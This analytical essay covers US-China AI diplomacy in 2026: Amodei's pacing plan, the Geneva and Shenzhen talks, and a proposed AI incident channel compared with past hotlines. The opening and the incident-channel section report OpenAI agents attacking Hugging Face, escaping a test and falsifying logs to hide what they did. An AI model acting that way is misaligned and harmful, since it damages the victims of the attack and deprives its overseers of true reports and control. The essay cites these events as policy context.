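In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for much more restraint than the states have asked for. He says his view hardened because AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which speeds up development, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what misaligned systems might do once they are more capable. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet. He would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but he would not halt training.

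His plan has three steps, and they depend on China to different degrees.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever anyone else did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They can do this without China, but only for as long as they stay ahead of it.
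3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. But he also hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. With a lead of eight months, a year's delay would put China four months ahead, unless China slowed too or the lead grew first.

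*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to widen the US lead over China by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and closing off remote access to data centres. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic likewise urges democracies not to make it easier for China to catch up. The timing is awkward because Amodei expects serious danger within a year, while the extra lead would take several years to build.

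It also makes the third step harder. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". Beijing would probably have objected to almost any American plan that kept the chip controls. Still, Amodei was asking China's government to cooperate on slowing down while telling his own to keep China behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a game-theory model to this and finds that the country behind keeps racing until it comes to fear a catastrophe more. Cutting its chip supply doesn't change that. The columnist notes that Amodei wrote three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

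In Amodei's defence, he doesn't ask for trust, and he fits each agreement to what governments could check. He would start by banning certain dangerous uses of AI, then move to testing models for acute risks and perhaps to limiting how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks a broad limit on progress is much less likely, because the reward for cheating would be enormous. Where a government can't check compliance well, he would keep the agreement small enough that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage.

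In November, Dario Amodei proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. He also opposes broad pre-emption of state laws, according to Zvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The first three elements would reduce the American lead only slightly and make sense whatever China does. The last two are the kind of rule that uses up that lead. Amodei repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

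### Whether American companies are racing against China or each other

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees a different race, in which a few American companies compete for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to be careful with what its chief executive, Amodei, says drives the industry. Amodei partly agrees with Karpf and also blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom.

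The companies' behavior gives Karpf some support. When Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI soon made the same promise, even though no Chinese company had. Amodei also says that he has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies usually then take more interest in the practices. Companies respond like this to rivals for the same staff and investors. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down.

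If that is right, the US government could remove much of the pressure by itself. An American company that delays a model alone loses customers to its American competitors, but a federal rule would delay all of them. Amodei's second step also needs the government, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. China's consent would matter only once the slowdown had used up the American lead.

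Chinese companies do compete with American ones for some customers, though. Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks on one company's tracking platform at around a fifth of the cost of American models, according to figures Kumari takes from Fortune. Firms such as Airbnb and Siemens have been trying them. An American rule that noticeably raised the price of routine work could push some of those customers towards models with weaker safeguards. Customers have fewer Chinese alternatives at the frontier, where the catastrophic risks are greatest and American models still do better on the hardest tasks.

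## What the official talks of 2024 to 2026 have produced

So far, neither government seems to have written an AI rule in return for the other's promise to write one. Their agreements since 2024 are modest. They have a written principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue that has met once in its present form, and a channel for AI incidents whose workings they haven't explained. The US Treasury Secretary also says the two presidents reached an understanding on military AI.

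### Why the Geneva meeting went badly

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

The two delegations had prepared to discuss different subjects. Washington sent people who worked on AI, including Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council and later testified for Anthropic. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation.

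Washington said its delegation discussed AI safety and complained about China's misuse of AI. Beijing said its delegation protested against American "restrictions and suppression" and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Neither delegation could do much about the other's complaint, because American officials sent to discuss testing couldn't lift chip controls, and Chinese specialists in American affairs couldn't explain how Chinese laboratories test their models.

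Better-matched delegations would probably have helped the meeting more than greater trust, which might have made it more pleasant. The learning Sheehan hopes for requires both sides to send people who know the work.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They also said that military AI should be developed prudently, without saying what that would rule out.

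The statement came four months after Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so its timing counts against the view that political trust has to come first. It also required no new commitment from Washington, because a 2022 review of American nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop".

The statement's weakness is that neither side defined human control. A president who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control but may have no way to tell whether the recommendation is wrong. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who considers the statement an important point of agreement but also sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and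 related systems.

### Twenty-eight months without a dialogue

Biden left office two months after Lima, and tariffs dominated the first year of Donald Trump's second term. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025, but official talks on AI did not resume. At their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, they agreed in principle to restart the talks. The two leaders did not formalise the dialogue at that point, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

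The AI dialogue began on 20 September in New York, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's economic policy. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent said the United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

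Putting AI under the trade talks has advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and both can get decisions from their presidents. But neither runs a laboratory or a military command. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, AsiaOne reports, while the US government divides the subject among several agencies. The arrangement also makes it easy to bargain over safety and chips together, which Sheehan and other American analysts want to avoid.

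Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and each government published an account of the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American account, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI". The Chinese account, reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), announces a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits". Both mention a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November, while Xinhua said it would meet in November.

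The two accounts differ mainly over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report kept to "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless for now, but it could cause problems if officials ever have to define an incident in writing. Otherwise the accounts match so closely that officials had probably agreed on the wording together. CBS News reports that both governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

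### What was said in Shenzhen and what was written down

In a speech on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare their best methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This is close to Sheehan's programme, and it would correct the main fault of the Geneva talks if both sides sent people who test models.

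The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. What they agreed about AI depends on whose account one reads.

Bessent said on American television the next day that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne. The first rule would apply to a drone choosing a target, but a general could satisfy the second by approving a campaign and leaving every later choice to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that Washington has not explained which rule it means.

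The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had said much the same in Shanghai in July. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems.

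VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. There are at least two explanations. Xi may have agreed to the rule in conversation and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a military promise. The second is somewhat more likely, because Beijing had no obvious reason to be embarrassed by such a promise. Its disarmament ambassador had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. Still, Beijing may have wanted to avoid a commitment that Washington could later accuse it of breaking.

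The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin published a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They could put an agreement in writing when they wanted to, so lack of time doesn't explain the missing text.

On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

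### Whether the November dialogue took place

Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), that the two governments had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. Three days later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) suggested that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system.

It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December. The Taiwanese newspaper reported that participants in the September session had asked only for another round before the end of the year, so a December meeting would still meet that looser deadline.

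On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures, but five days later the AI dialogue was apparently still scheduled. In 2024, by contrast, Beijing suspended nuclear talks over a dispute about Taiwan.

| Result | Did both governments publish it? | Level of cooperation |
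|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Each published its own account, with different complaints | Exchange of information, though little of it |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes | Reciprocal limit without checks, which each side had its own reasons to keep |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes | Exchange of information |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Incident notification, once it works |
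| Humans in major military operations, November 2026 | No, the account is Bessent's | Reciprocal limit without checks, if Beijing agrees that it made one |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | No, Trump announced them without a text | Too vague to place |

The two governments have not agreed to any verified limits on AI. The talks haven't produced parallel regulation either, but exchanging testing methods could help each country write better rules of its own.

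### Whether the incident channel needs trust

The incident channel is the best available test of whether trust must come first, because it requires more of the two governments than a conversation does. Two commentators quoted in Lim and Kok seem to disagree about this. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao Qian at Tsinghua, says that the channel "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust" and that they only have to recognise their shared vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, says of the dialogue that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

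Sun is describing a way to pass on warnings, while Chen is describing harder subjects he would leave to later meetings, such as AI weapons and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Chen also thinks small deals can build trust. In November he told The Straits Times that progress on farm trade, which is relatively easy, could "build more mutual trust". Both men would start with something modest, and they disagree mainly about how far the two governments can go before they trust each other.

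The events of September support Sun's view, at least about reaching an agreement. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Less than three weeks later the two governments agreed on the channel.

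But agreeing to open a line is easy, because the agreement doesn't oblige anyone to answer it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who also spoke to Lim and Kok, thinks the channel is well within reach but doubts that the governments will use it effectively, and earlier lines give him some reason for doubt.

### What happened when one side called

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after some messages between their leaders had taken many hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and China agreed on a line between their presidents in the late 1990s and one between their defence ministries in 2008.

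| Year | What had happened | What came of the attempt to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during its war with Egypt and other Arab states | Washington told Moscow that the warplanes it was sending were going to help the ship, and Moscow passed this on to Egypt |
| 1979 | The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan | Jimmy Carter demanded a withdrawal. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed its president |
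| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists | American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and Jiang Zemin took Bill Clinton's call only after a week |
| 2001 | An American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died | Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours, and held the plane's crew for eleven days |
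| 2020–21 | Chinese leaders feared an American attack | General Mark Milley, the top American officer, twice called his Chinese counterpart, who took both calls |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory | China's defence minister refused to talk to his American counterpart |

The causes of the failures were mostly political, not technical. In 1999 and 2001 Chinese officials needed time to decide their position. In 2023 the defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call, so its silence was a protest. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers have no authority to start talking before then.

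In the calls that worked, the side receiving the message wanted the information and had reasons other than the caller's honesty to believe it. Moscow in 1967 and Beijing in 2020 both had reason to fear an attack. In 1967, Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could see where the planes went. In 2020 and 2021, Milley said no attack was coming, and none came. Moscow and Washington did not trust each other in 1967, so this record supports Sun's view.

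The Belgrade bombing is harder for him to explain, and is the closest of these cases to the one that worries Xiao. The US government said that its planners had used an outdated map and mistaken the Chinese embassy for a Yugoslav military office. Many people in China, including officials, didn't believe that a military with such advanced weapons could make such a crude mistake. When Jiang finally took the call, he heard an explanation he couldn't check. A faster line probably wouldn't have made it more convincing.

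An AI company's account of an accident may sound just as implausible. A government would sound strange saying "Our AI agents escaped from a test and attacked you by themselves," even if it were true.

### What the AI line would need

The American and Soviet governments took several practical steps that made communication easier. Their hotline carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour. In 1971 the two governments agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. From 1988 they exchanged routine notices through centres staffed day and night, so that a message in a crisis would not be the first they had sent.

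None of this is public for the AI channel. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Experts already differ over the threshold for reporting an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website and damaged nothing,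 Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. The lower threshold would produce more messages and give both governments more practice using the channel. It would also reveal more about how often American agents get out of control, and each admission would give Beijing something to complain about.

The most detailed proposals come from two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, who published them in September. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. She told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting such systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and he wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't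 use the same words for different practices.

Jiang also proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that, without any human decision, one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, the other country's system could treat the response as an attack, and the exchange could escalate before anyone understood it. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

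A government can send such a message only if it knows that something has happened. The widely cited attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, between 11 and 13 July, is discouraging on this point. According to OpenAI's August report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and the agents had falsified logs to hide what they did. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, an American official on the line would have had nothing both true and useful to say for a week.

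Triolo therefore says that both governments first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law gives companies 15 days to report and New York's gives them 72 hours, which is far too long for a hotline, and the reports go to state offices. A federal law that gave companies a few hours to warn a national office would help the hotline more than another summit would, and Congress could pass one without consulting Beijing.

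The hierarchy problem Freeman describes needs a different remedy. The two governments could agree in advance on a few standard messages, such as Jiang's three, and authorise the duty officer to send them without asking anyone. Xi would have to approve the arrangement only once, before any crisis. The officer could also attach technical details, such as the addresses from which the agents operated, that the other side could check against its own records. The recipient could then judge the message on more than its opinion of the sender.

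Even so, some trust may be needed. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An adversary may be able to use the logs that prove an incident was an accident to learn how a new model works or how to break into it. A government that expects the other to exploit the information will send less of it, and the omissions will look suspicious.

### What the friendship between Trump and Xi is worth

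Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times. They hugged, and the next day Trump called Xi his friend. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft that week's chip restrictions, sat beside Trump as he spoke.

One could argue that trust between the leaders mattered because their friendship kept a bad week from becoming a crisis. Xi may also think that Trump means well and that his officials don't. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option", because Beijing sees the restrictions as the work of one faction in a divided administration and wants the president on its side. If she is right, Xi's warmth reflects a calculation about Trump's interests and is little evidence of whether Xi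 trusts him. A hug is also a weak signal in Kydd's terms, since a leader who planned to break his word could offer one just as easily.

Trump's statements that week are difficult to reconcile. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced the joint guardrails and said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times.

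Trump may object to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents, since he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead, which would make the statements consistent. Or Trump may have no settled view.

Trump's friendship with Xi only partly explains his change of tone on guardrails, because he had already softened after his party lost Congress and before he flew to Shenzhen. KJZZ adds that a growing number of technology outages in the United States had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. These are the kind of domestic reasons we would expect if Sheehan's argument is right.

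The relationship may still be useful if officials in Beijing won't answer a call until the top leader approves, because Xi's consent would then matter more than any number of meetings between the two leaders' staffs. He could give standing permission for the incident channel while relations are warm, and his officials could keep using it after Trump leaves office in two years, much as the missile treaty outlasted Reagan's presidency.

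Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Agreeing on a threshold for alerts and naming an office on each side would be a small result for a fourth summit, but it would let the channel start operating before the truce expires.
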